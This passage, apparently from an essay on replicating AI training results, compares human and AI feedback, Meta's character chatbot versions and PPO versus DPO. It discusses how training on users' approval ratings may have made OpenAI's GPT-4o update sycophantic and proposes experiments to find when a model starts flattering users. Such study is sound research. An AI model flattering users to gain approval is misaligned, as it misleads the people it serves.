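| Cursor's training on accepted suggestions | A simplified reward formula | Users |
| Meta's heart experiment | A detailed paper | Users |
| Meta's 15 versions of its character chatbot | A detailed paper | Users, then judgements |
| OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update | Two public explanations | Disclosure |

With a few million dollars, a group could repeat Llama 3.1's rounds of human feedback by hiring annotators, retraining its model on each batch and collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Tülu 3's benchmark scores suggest that the group might gain little on those benchmarks. But Tülu 3 learned from models that companies had already tuned, so its scores don't show that Meta's spending was wasted. A fairer test would train one copy of Olmo's base model on fresh human comparisons and another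 on AI judgements of the same answers, then have people who took no part in the training compare the two. At the prices in Lambert's small contract, the human work would cost far more than the computing.

Meta's character chatbot is harder to replicate because each version began with people's conversations with the previous one. A university could pay annotators to chat with its characters and compare the replies, but it would lack the engagement figures that revealed that V12 had failed.

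Companies could resolve the uncertainty about PPO with little effort. A company that believes PPO beats DPO by a wide margin could name the tests, model size and amount of data without releasing the data itself. Academic groups could then try to match those conditions.

Outsiders can study whether training on user approval makes models sycophantic, but they can't test whether it caused the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. A university could train an open model with increasing weight on predicted approval and find the point at which it begins to flatter users. That would show that the explanation is plausible. Only OpenAI can test it directly, by retraining GPT-4o without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It could publish the difference in sycophancy without releasing any conversations.
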